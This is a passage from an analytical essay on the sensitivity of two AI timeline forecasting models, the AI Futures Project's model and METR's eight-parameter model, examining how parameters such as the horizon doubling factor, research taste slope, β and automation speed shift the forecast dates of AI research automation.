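| Self-improvement | How quickly taste improves; how much better top researchers are than median ones; how fast new ideas get harder to find |

In December, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's inputs and 2029 with Daniel Kokotajlo's. The modellers say that data support only some of these inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

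### Which parameters move which output

The modellers also published what one of them called a basic sensitivity analysis. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the five most influential parameters became the main sliders on the website. Users can change the other parameters in a separate section and switch off some features.

The five sliders cover both timelines and takeoff, but different parameters have the strongest effect on each. Thomas Kwa, who later wrote METR's note, found that the Automated Coder date is very sensitive to the three parameters that describe the horizon trend: its present doubling time, the change in difficulty between doublings, and the horizon required. The time from that date to superintelligence is very sensitive to the taste slope, which measures how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

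Kwa also listed six parameters that could lengthen this takeoff to more than 6.5 years. One is the speed research would reach with unlimited coding labour. He thought it was on the list mostly because its 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. This suggests that the analysis, like Davidson's, varies each parameter across its own plausible range, so a wide range can raise a parameter's rank.

The horizon parameters do affect takeoff, but apparently only by changing when it starts. Kwa noticed that making horizon growth less superexponential lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers then delayed the Automated Coder to about 2040 in several ways:

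| Change to the settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling only 1% easier than the last | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longest available horizon requirement, doublings 5% easier, doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

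Takeoff took almost the same time in each case. The modeller's main explanation was that computing power grows more slowly by 2040, so new chips speed up a later takeoff less.

### When research taste can drive growth alone

Taste improves software, and better software improves taste. Whether this loop accelerates without extra chips or better coding depends on *m*, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and on β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find. The simple formula behind Davidson and Houlden's threshold applies here too, with *m*/β in place of *r*. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes

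2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

With Lifland's December medians, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. Growth would accelerate only if *m* exceeded β, a condition the modellers call a taste-only singularity. It holds in 38% of his simulations.

The forecasters' later choices of taste slope fall on both sides of this threshold. In the model, *m* is proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of the ratio between top and median researchers' taste. The next table assumes that Lifland's December slope was 2.1, as it was in April 2026, and keeps β at 0.315 for everyone:

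| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste relative to the median | Change in time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 | +21% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | +7% |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | −8% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | 4 | −11% |

Lifland calls the slope by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Yet the AI Futures Project reports that when he lowered Kokotajlo's slope from 3.0 to 2.1 and changed nothing else, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose only from 1 year to 1.75. Under the formula, this change would make growth through taste alone slow down instead of speeding up. But the full model also includes growing computing power and better coding, and with Kokotajlo's inputs takeoff begins in 2028, while the number of chips is still growing quickly. The same change would probably add more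 time to a takeoff that began in 2040.

Lifland's December simulations also show that a fast takeoff doesn't require the taste-only condition. Superintelligence arrived within three years of the Automated Coder in 43% of runs, so at least five of those percentage points came from runs in which the condition failed.

### How much easier each doubling becomes

The modellers call the disputed parameter the doubling difficulty growth factor. It applies to the effective compute each doubling takes, rather than the time it takes. A value of 1 means exponential growth, a lower value means superexponential growth, and a higher value means each doubling is harder than the last. Lifland's median is 0.92.

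According to METR, this factor could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa, the note's author, uses this to argue that the model is too sensitive to time horizons, but he doesn't give the settings behind either date. Other people have reported runs with clearer settings:

| Who ran it | Factor | Other inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum user | 1 | Probably the website's defaults | 2042 |
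| One of the modellers | 0.99 | The website's defaults | January 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | 1 | His own | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | 1 | His own, with the horizon doubling every four months | 2030 |

The website's defaults seem to have been Lifland's, since they included his estimate of the required horizon. If Kwa also used them, his date of 2049 is later than exponential growth would give, so he must have assumed that doublings get harder.

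Switching to exponential growth therefore delays the Automated Coder by about 11 years with Lifland's inputs and five with Kokotajlo's. One reason is that in December Lifland thought an Automated Coder needed a horizon of 125 working years, while Kokotajlo thought it needed three. A simplified calculation shows the interaction. It starts from a horizon of 30 minutes, doubles it first in 5.5 months, the median that both men used in December, and leaves out changes in the growth of effective compute:

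| Horizon required | Years if each doubling is 8% easier | Years if all doublings are equal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 125 years | 4.5 | 8.7 | 4.1 |

A longer requirement adds doublings, and the factor affects the last ones most. The delays in the full model are more than twice as long, probably because computing power and research staff also grow more slowly in later years in that model, so doublings delayed until the 2030s take even longer.

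The 2049 and 2042 dates come without probabilities, so how much weight the 2042 run deserves depends on how likely the reader thinks exponential growth is. At 5%, the run deserves little weight, but at 60% it is close to a central forecast. The two dates also don't show the parameter's average effect over the other inputs. That average could be closer to Kokotajlo's five years than to Lifland's 11.

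### The dispute over superexponential growth

The modellers' main argument is still that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

In comments on the December model, the AI Futures Project referred a physicist who doubted this to a toy model. Suppose a person working on a task gains one unit of performance an hour, while an AI starts one unit ahead but gains only half a unit an hour. The person catches up after two hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI's rate rises to 0.75, its horizon is four hours, and at 0.875 it is eight. Each doubling of the horizon takes half as large an increase in the rate as the one before. At a rate of 1, the person never catches up, so the AI's horizon is infinite.

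The physicist answered that an infinite horizon makes no sense, because extra time helps less and less and any finite system eventually reaches a ceiling. This does not defeat the argument, because the modellers' horizon compares AI with people. If people reach a ceiling too, an AI with a higher one stays ahead however long both work, so a finite machine can have an infinite horizon in this sense.

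The physicist's other, more damaging point is that an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman, because a programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing code does only ten years of coding. The physicist thought that even a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough. The trend could then stay exponential well past human ability, as chess programs have kept improving at a steady rate since they overtook people.

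In the simplified calculation, exponential growth to a one-month horizon takes 3.8 years and superexponential growth to a three-year horizon takes 3.9. A critic can therefore reject the modellers' curve but reach almost the same date by requiring a shorter horizon. The tests above change only the factor, so they combine the critic's growth rate with the modellers' horizon requirement, a pairing that neither side may believe. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that he should have kept the other inputs fixed in his own test, because exponential growth would change what a given horizon means.

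Another reader thought that superexponential growth might describe the measuring scale rather than AI's abilities. If horizons grow superexponentially while abilities improve steadily, a ten-year horizon arrives sooner but is less impressive, and an Automated Coder might need a longer one. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That reply is reasonable if the forecaster set the required horizon by asking which tasks the AI must complete, but much weaker if the forecaster first pictured a level of ability and then guessed the matching horizon.

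Newer data have not settled the matter. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* forecast, pointed out that METR's exponential trend had held up for almost a year after publication, while the superexponential growth in that forecast had not appeared. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but in December Kokotajlo leaned against reading this as the start of superexponential growth. Other benchmarks sped up as well, including some where there was no reason to expect superexponential growth. Companies had also begun to use far more computation for reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep increasing it at that pace for long.

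By August 2026 the modellers relied less on this parameter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that disagreement about superexponential horizon growth can produce vastly different forecasts, and it now gives coding uplift the most weight.

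The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months. By comparison, the horizon requirements of one year and 125 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland used in April are seven doublings apart.

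The uncertainty has partly moved to the starting value for uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting at 1.04 instead of 2 delays the arrival date by almost two years. Employees in an Anthropic survey estimated an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward by eight months.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs and ran them through the same model of effective compute, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values. Combining the methods reduces the doubling factor's effect on the pooled forecast but does not resolve the disagreement about its value.

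### Inputs estimated from the same data

The present horizon and its doubling time both come from METR's measurements, so errors in them should be related. If the newest systems happened to score too well, a fitted line would be both too high at the end and too steep. The modellers describe correlations between parameters for progress in coding and in research taste, but they don't mention one between the present horizon and its doubling time in their account of the simulation.

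Ignoring the correlation between errors in the level and the growth rate would make the forecast somewhat too confident. Suppose 12 measurements are evenly spaced over two years, and each typically misses the true trend by half a doubling. In a straight-line fit, the errors in the final level and the growth rate have a correlation of 0.85. Extending the line by 13.6 doublings, from 30 minutes to three years, gives a standard error of nine months, compared with eight months if the two errors are treated as independent. The difference is small because nearly all the error in a long extrapolation comes from error in the growth rate.

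The present doubling time and the doubling factor are more strongly linked. If a forecaster fits a curve instead of a straight line to evenly spaced data, the errors in the curve's final growth rate and in its curvature have a correlation of about 0.97, because the same few recent systems determine both. The modellers set the factor largely by judgement, but a recent burst of progress can still persuade a forecaster both to shorten the doubling time and to expect more acceleration. Sampling the two independently would produce too few runs in which both are too optimistic or both too pessimistic.

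The correlations that the modellers did include affect how the arrival date relates to takeoff speed. In 17% of Lifland's simulations, taste-only growth is at least as aggressive as under the median settings of the *AI 2027* takeoff model. The share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder, the milestone from *AI 2027*, arrives in 2027. Someone who expects a 2027 arrival should therefore expect a faster takeoff than the overall forecast gives.

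The modellers built in part of this association by linking coding progress to taste progress. The rest comes from parameters that strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the milestone. Kokotajlo is not sure the relationship is right. He thinks a late takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then. The model also has more chips in later years, but their number grows more slowly, which makes late takeoffs longer.

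### Dividing a revision among its causes

The modellers change several inputs at once when they update a forecast, and readers want to know which change mattered most. If inputs interact, the answer depends on the order in which the changes are applied.

For example, with median inputs, the move from the *AI 2027* model to the new one delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The modellers attribute about two of the five years to weaker automation effects before the milestone, and about one year each to new parameter values, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments. Because the inputs interact, splitting the total this way requires making the changes in a particular order or averaging over several orders. The total also depends on the starting point. The delay is just over three years when measured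 from the old model's exponential version, which gave September 2028.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. The project also added new AI systems to the data and switched to a newer version of METR's tests. The update lists these changes as reasons for the earlier date but doesn't give the number of months each contributed.

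For the first two, the simplified calculation gives a combined shift of 15 months. The doubling time accounts for 12.7 of those months if it changes first and 11.8 if it changes second, so the order hardly matters here and the doubling time is the main cause either way.

Lifland did break down a related difference, the one between his forecasts and Kokotajlo's, after a reader asked about it. The AI Futures Project reports that he started from Kokotajlo's median inputs, which gave an arrival date of June 2028 for the Automated Coder. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to his own 4.5 delayed arrival to October 2028. Then changing the required horizon from one year to 125 years delayed it to December 2029. In this order, the doubling time accounts for four months of the delay and the required horizon for 14.

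He did not report the reverse order, but it can be estimated. Measured from April 2026, changing the doubling time first made the wait 15% longer, and then changing the requirement made it 47% longer. If these percentages held in either order, changing the requirement first would add about 12 months and then changing the doubling time would add about six, raising the doubling time's share from 22% to about 33%. Slower growth in later years could raise that share further, because the doubling time change would apply to a later part of the forecast.

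Lifland's median inputs give November 2029, so the remaining differences between the two forecasters together move the date about one month earlier. They could still be important individually if some delay the Automated Coder and others bring it forward.

Order matters far more for the disputed factor. Suppose a forecaster begins with exponential growth and a 125-year requirement, then switches to doublings that get 8% easier and a three-year requirement. In the simplified calculation, the forecast moves 4.8 years closer:

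| Changed first | Years due to the requirement | Years due to the growth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Growth curve | 0.7 | 4.1 |

The requirement accounts for half of the revision when the inputs are changed in one order and a seventh in the other. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley effects do for variance, attributes 1.6 years to the requirement and 3.2 to the curve. This divides the total fairly, but anyone deciding whether to change just one input still needs the separate rows.

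In its August update, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading system's training run explicitly. This lengthens takeoff, because a company has to train a new system before it benefits from better software. In the same update, Lifland raised his taste slope and his estimate of how far top researchers exceed median ones, which shortens takeoff. The project charts the effect of the training-run change on its own, once with Lifland's inputs and once with Kokotajlo's, so readers can see it before the other changes partly offset it.

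It also clarified that the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The forecasters had previously been inconsistent about this. If a date moved for this reason, the change would come from the forecasters answering a different question and could not be attributed to the 33 parameters.

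## METR's eight-parameter model: averaging over the other inputs

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizons, which avoids the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to them. Its milestone is 99% automation of AI research and development, and Kwa gives the median date as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He plotted the median date against each parameter while drawing the others from their distributions, which is close to what Davidson's reviewer had asked for.

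### Two equations

The first equation is the law of research progress, with research input split into labour and computing power:

growth rate of *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ ÷ *S*^β

*S* is the efficiency of algorithms, *L* is human research labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *L* ÷ (1 − *f*) is therefore the human labour on each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute, respectively, speed up progress, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

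The second equation gives the automated share:

*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* ÷ *E*)^*v*

*C* × *S* is effective compute, and *E* is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent *v* is the velocity of automation. Kwa usually discusses its inverse, 1/*v*, which measures how slowly automation responds to better AI. Going from 50% automation to 73% takes *e*^(1/*v*) times as much effective compute. That is 4.5 times as much if 1/*v* is 1.5, and 67 times as much if it is 4.2.

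The difference grows with larger increases in automation. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% multiplies the left side of the equation by 165, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^(1/*v*), which is about 2,000 at the fast end of Kwa's range and two billion at the slow end.

Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses, based on other timeline models and on asking around:

| Input | Assumption |
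|---|---|
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Automated share *f* in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, *L* | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power, *C* | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

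He draws the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from zero at one end of the range to a peak, then falls to zero at the other. This makes extreme values rare. If the peak is in the middle, β exceeds 0.9 in 4% of draws, compared with 14% if all values were equally likely.

A single run with every input at the middle of its range, and with the growth of labour and chips slowing at the start of 2030, reaches 99% automation in August 2032. This is close to Kwa's median, so the calculations below start from this run and change one or two inputs. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the date would be September 2031. So in this model, the gains from automation don't fully make up for harder research and slower growth in chips.

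### The published sensitivity analysis

Kwa plots the median year of 99% automation at a series of values for each parameter. He finds that raising β and 1/*v* delays the date most, and that the other parameters have modest effects. In the middle run, the date changes by almost nine years across the range of 1/*v* and by five years across the range of β. Moving the present automated share from 25% to 50% changes the date by about two years.

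Kwa explains that labour's share doesn't have the large effect one might expect, because labour and compute both grow quickly. In the middle run, computing power grows about 270-fold by August 2032. Human labour per remaining task grows about 1,300-fold, mostly because fewer tasks remain. Raising labour's share from 0.12 to 0.35 therefore shifts weight from compute to labour, which grows somewhat faster. By 2032 this raises research input by about 40%, which brings the arrival date forward by only a few months.

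This result depends on the assumed growth in computing power, which the analysis doesn't vary. If computing power stayed fixed while labour per task grew 1,300-fold, the same change in labour's share would raise research input more than fourfold. Labour's share could then be one of the most influential parameters.

### How close this comes to an average effect

Davidson's reviewer wanted the average effect of each parameter, and Kwa's design correctly averages over the other inputs. But Kwa reports medians instead of means, and the difference between two medians is not the typical change in a run. Medians suited Davidson's model because AI had not arrived by 2100 in many of its runs. In Kwa's model the supply of chips keeps growing, so AI still arrives in the late runs, and he could also have reported means.

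Kwa draws his inputs independently, but α and ζ are correlated because he calculates them from the same two inputs, labour's share and the combined returns. A higher labour share raises α and lowers ζ, and if both inputs have triangular distributions that peak in the middle, the correlation is about −0.65. Sorting the runs by α would therefore mix the effect of a higher α with that of a lower ζ. Plotting the date against labour's share avoids this problem, because that input is independent of the others.

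Kwa also calculates *E*, using the present automated share and 1/*v*. When 1/*v* rises, *E* changes so that AI still does the same share of tasks in January 2026. His curve for slowness therefore keeps present-day AI fixed and moves the end point further away. A wider FLOP gap has a similar effect when the gap starts from what AI can already do.

### Does a date after 2036 need two late inputs?

Kwa concludes from the plot that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. At a β of 0.9 the median is still 2034, and the median reaches 2036 only when 1/*v* exceeds 3.6. He also suspects that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

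His own curve for slowness contradicts the first claim. When 1/*v* is far enough above 3.6, the median arrival date is later than 2036, even though β is drawn from its whole range. Slow automation alone is therefore enough to delay arrival past 2036 in a typical run.

Single-parameter curves can't settle a claim about two parameters, because each curve averages over the other one. *Taking Distributions Seriously*, on interpreting models with interactions, recommends showing two variables at once in a contour plot or heatmap, with the remaining variables at central values. A small table does the same job. These are the years of 99% automation, with every other input at its middle value:

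| 1/*v* | β = 0.3 | β = 0.65 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2028.1 | 2028.9 | 2029.4 |
| 2.85 | 2029.9 | 2032.6 | 2034.3 |
| 3.6 | 2031.1 | 2035.3 | 2037.7 |
| 4.2 | 2032.3 | 2037.6 | 2040.6 |

Kwa is right about β. At the middle value of 1/*v*, even the highest β in his range, 1, gives a date of late 2034. But if 1/*v* is 4.2, a β of about 0.55 is enough for a date after 2036, and that is below the middle of its range. A late date does rule out a low β. At a β of 0.3, even the slowest automation Kwa allows gives a date of 2032.

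In the table, the effect of β also depends strongly on the speed of automation, an interaction that neither of Kwa's curves shows. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.9 delays the date by 1.3 years when automation is fast and by 8.3 years when it is slow. Slow automation requires more growth in effective compute, so diminishing returns have longer to act.

Interpolating the table and weighting it by triangular distributions with central peaks gives about a 7% chance of a date after 2036. Treating 1/*v* above 3.6 and β above 0.9 as the conditions for a late date would greatly understate this chance, because the probability that both hold is only 0.4%. The true figure for Kwa's model is probably above 7%, because his median crosses 2036 at a slightly lower 1/*v* than in this calculation and the other inputs vary too.

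A looser version of his claim holds, since both 1/*v* and β are above their middle values in about nine out of ten of these late combinations. Anyone with the simulation file could check this directly by looking at the inputs of the runs that arrive after 2036.

Many runs can also fall after 2036 even when the median is earlier. With β at 0.9, the median is 2034, but the date falls after 2036 whenever 1/*v* is above about 3.2, which happens in roughly a quarter of draws.

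### What the fixed assumptions hide

A model with fewer parameters is easier to understand and, Kwa argues, less prone to overfitting. But its sensitivity analysis can only cover uncertainty about the inputs it varies. In METR's model, five of the eight inputs have ranges, while the growth of labour, the growth of chips and the starting growth of algorithms each have a single value or path.

If human labour and computing power both stopped growing at the start of 2030, the middle run would reach 99% automation in about 2048 instead of 2032, a bigger change than any of the published curves could show. Kwa's definition of hitting a wall includes a slowdown in compute and labour around 2030, but the sensitivity plot doesn't show that such a slowdown could outweigh β and 1/*v* together.

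A commenter on METR's note reached a similar conclusion after rerunning the model with β set so high that algorithms never improved. The commenter reported still getting 99% automation by 2045. With the middle values used here, growth in computing power alone produces 99% automation in about 2049. Either way, the first equation contributes less than it appears to, and the date depends heavily on the assumed growth of chips and the shape of the automation curve.

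The model fixes that shape too. Kwa chose an S-shaped curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1, and because he finds it intuitive that each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. If automation instead becomes half as fast once AI can do 90% of tasks, perhaps because the last tasks need information that no company has collected, the middle run finishes five years later, in mid-2037. Data from 2026 can't rule this out, because AI in the model is still far below 90% then.

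The starting growth rate of algorithmic efficiency seems to matter less. Cutting it from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year delays the middle run by only seven months. After a few years, β and the growth of research input determine how fast efficiency grows, so the starting rate hardly matters. Kwa nevertheless names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties, along with the link between effective compute and automation.

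But anyone who learned that algorithms had been improving half as fast would also change β. If the same growth in research input produced less progress, improvements must be harder to find than Kwa assumed. With algorithmic growth of 2.5-fold and a β of 0.9, the date moves to late 2034, a delay of more than two years. Changing only the starting rate misses most of that delay.

One of the AI Futures modellers said the result gives an implausibly high probability that 99% automation will come before 2040. The table supports this, because only the slowest combinations in it give dates after 2040, and these make up less than 1% of draws when the other inputs are at their middle values. Kwa agreed that he is much less certain overall than his model implies, and said he might need other simple models to cover long timelines.

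Another commenter on METR's note objected that Kwa, in presenting the change from 33 parameters to eight, seemed to treat the AI Futures Model's range of 2028 to 2049 for the Automated Coder as a fault. The commenter argued that a good model of an uncertain question should give an uncertain answer. Kwa replied that modellers shouldn't widen their intervals artificially to match their overall doubts. He said a mismatch between the two more likely comes from factors outside the model, and the modeller has to decide whether they are worth adding.

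Kwa's reply defends the model well, but it doesn't justify reading the sensitivity plot as a list of what matters for timelines. Removing an uncertain parameter makes a forecast more reliable only if better evidence replaces it. Kwa argues that it is easier to measure AI's effect on researchers' productivity than to say what a 125-year time horizon means. He may be right, and the AI Futures modeller agreed that direct measurements could plausibly be the better guide by the end of 2026. In February, though, Kwa conceded that his range for productivity was an educated guess, just like the other model's ranges for time horizons.

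### How the structure differs from the AI Futures Model

Some of the simplifications should make Kwa's forecast later than the AI Futures Model's, and at least one should make it earlier:

| Question | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Direction Kwa gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI ever do all the coding or research? | Yes, all coding at a finite level of effective compute | No, the share only approaches 100% | Later |
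| Can extra work on one task replace work on another? | Slightly | No | Later |
| Can extra labour always make up for scarce compute? | No, the two are slight complements | Yes, though less and less | Earlier |
| Can automated tasks hold up research? | Yes, at first | No | None specific to this choice |
| Where does the requirement come from? | Time horizons | Present automation and 1/*v* | None specific to this choice |
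| Does research taste improve separately? | Yes | No | None specific to this choice |

Kwa says that the treatment of labour and compute, unlike the other differences, shortens his timelines. The reader who reran the model tested this choice by letting scarce compute slow research, which added perhaps two years. Kwa had argued that the choice wouldn't matter much, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period.

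His general statement doesn't seem right for automated tasks. Assuming that they never hold up research makes modeled progress faster, so this simplification should also bring the arrival date forward. The effect may be small, since AI systems usually work much faster than people on tasks they can do.

The first version of METR's note listed a third conservative assumption, that time horizons don't grow superexponentially. Kwa removed it a day later, when he revised his comparison with the AI Futures Model. His model doesn't use time horizons, so it includes no assumption about how they grow. Capability in the model grows more slowly than exponentially partly because of the chosen parameter values, and counting this slower growth as a single assumption with a known effect on the date would be misleading.

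Nobody has published runs that switch these choices one at a time from one model's version to the other's. The models' similar dates are therefore weak evidence that the simplifications are harmless, since several errors of a year or two could cancel out.

### Measuring the two inputs that matter

β and 1/*v* are also hard to measure. In the forum discussion, Kwa showed how two observations of uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour, could limit 1/*v*. He took an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 from the AI Futures website, which in his model means 37.5% automation. He assumed at most 20% automation a year earlier, and 45-fold growth in effective compute in between. Together these imply that 1/*v* is no higher than about 4.35.

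The AI Futures modeller then told him that the website was out of date and the uplift should have been 1.8. With that figure, automation is 44% and the upper limit on 1/*v* falls to 3.3. The uplift was itself a guess, and changing it by 0.2 moves the limit enough to make a difference of about four years in the middle run. If effective compute grew 13-fold in the year instead of 45-fold, the limit would be 2.9 with the original uplift and 2.2 with the corrected one.

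METR's *Notes* page lists newer evidence on uplift but no revised version of the model. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

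The middle run of the February model has an uplift of only about 1.8 by then. Setting the automated share to 60%, which corresponds to an uplift of 2.5, brings 99% automation forward by about a year. If anything, this understates the change, because the July estimate is of how much faster each researcher works, which is worth more than the same increase in the number of researchers. But the estimate covers only one company, and AI may write longer code to do the same job. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of his calculation where AI helps less with high-stakes code.

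The same data bear on the assumption that tasks can't substitute for each other. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding would only let researchers double their other work, using the time they had spent coding, so code output could only double too. That limit rules out both an eightfold increase and the 4.4-fold increase that remains after correcting for longer code. Unless much of the new code adds little to research, the February model was too pessimistic on this point, as Kwa had intended it to be.
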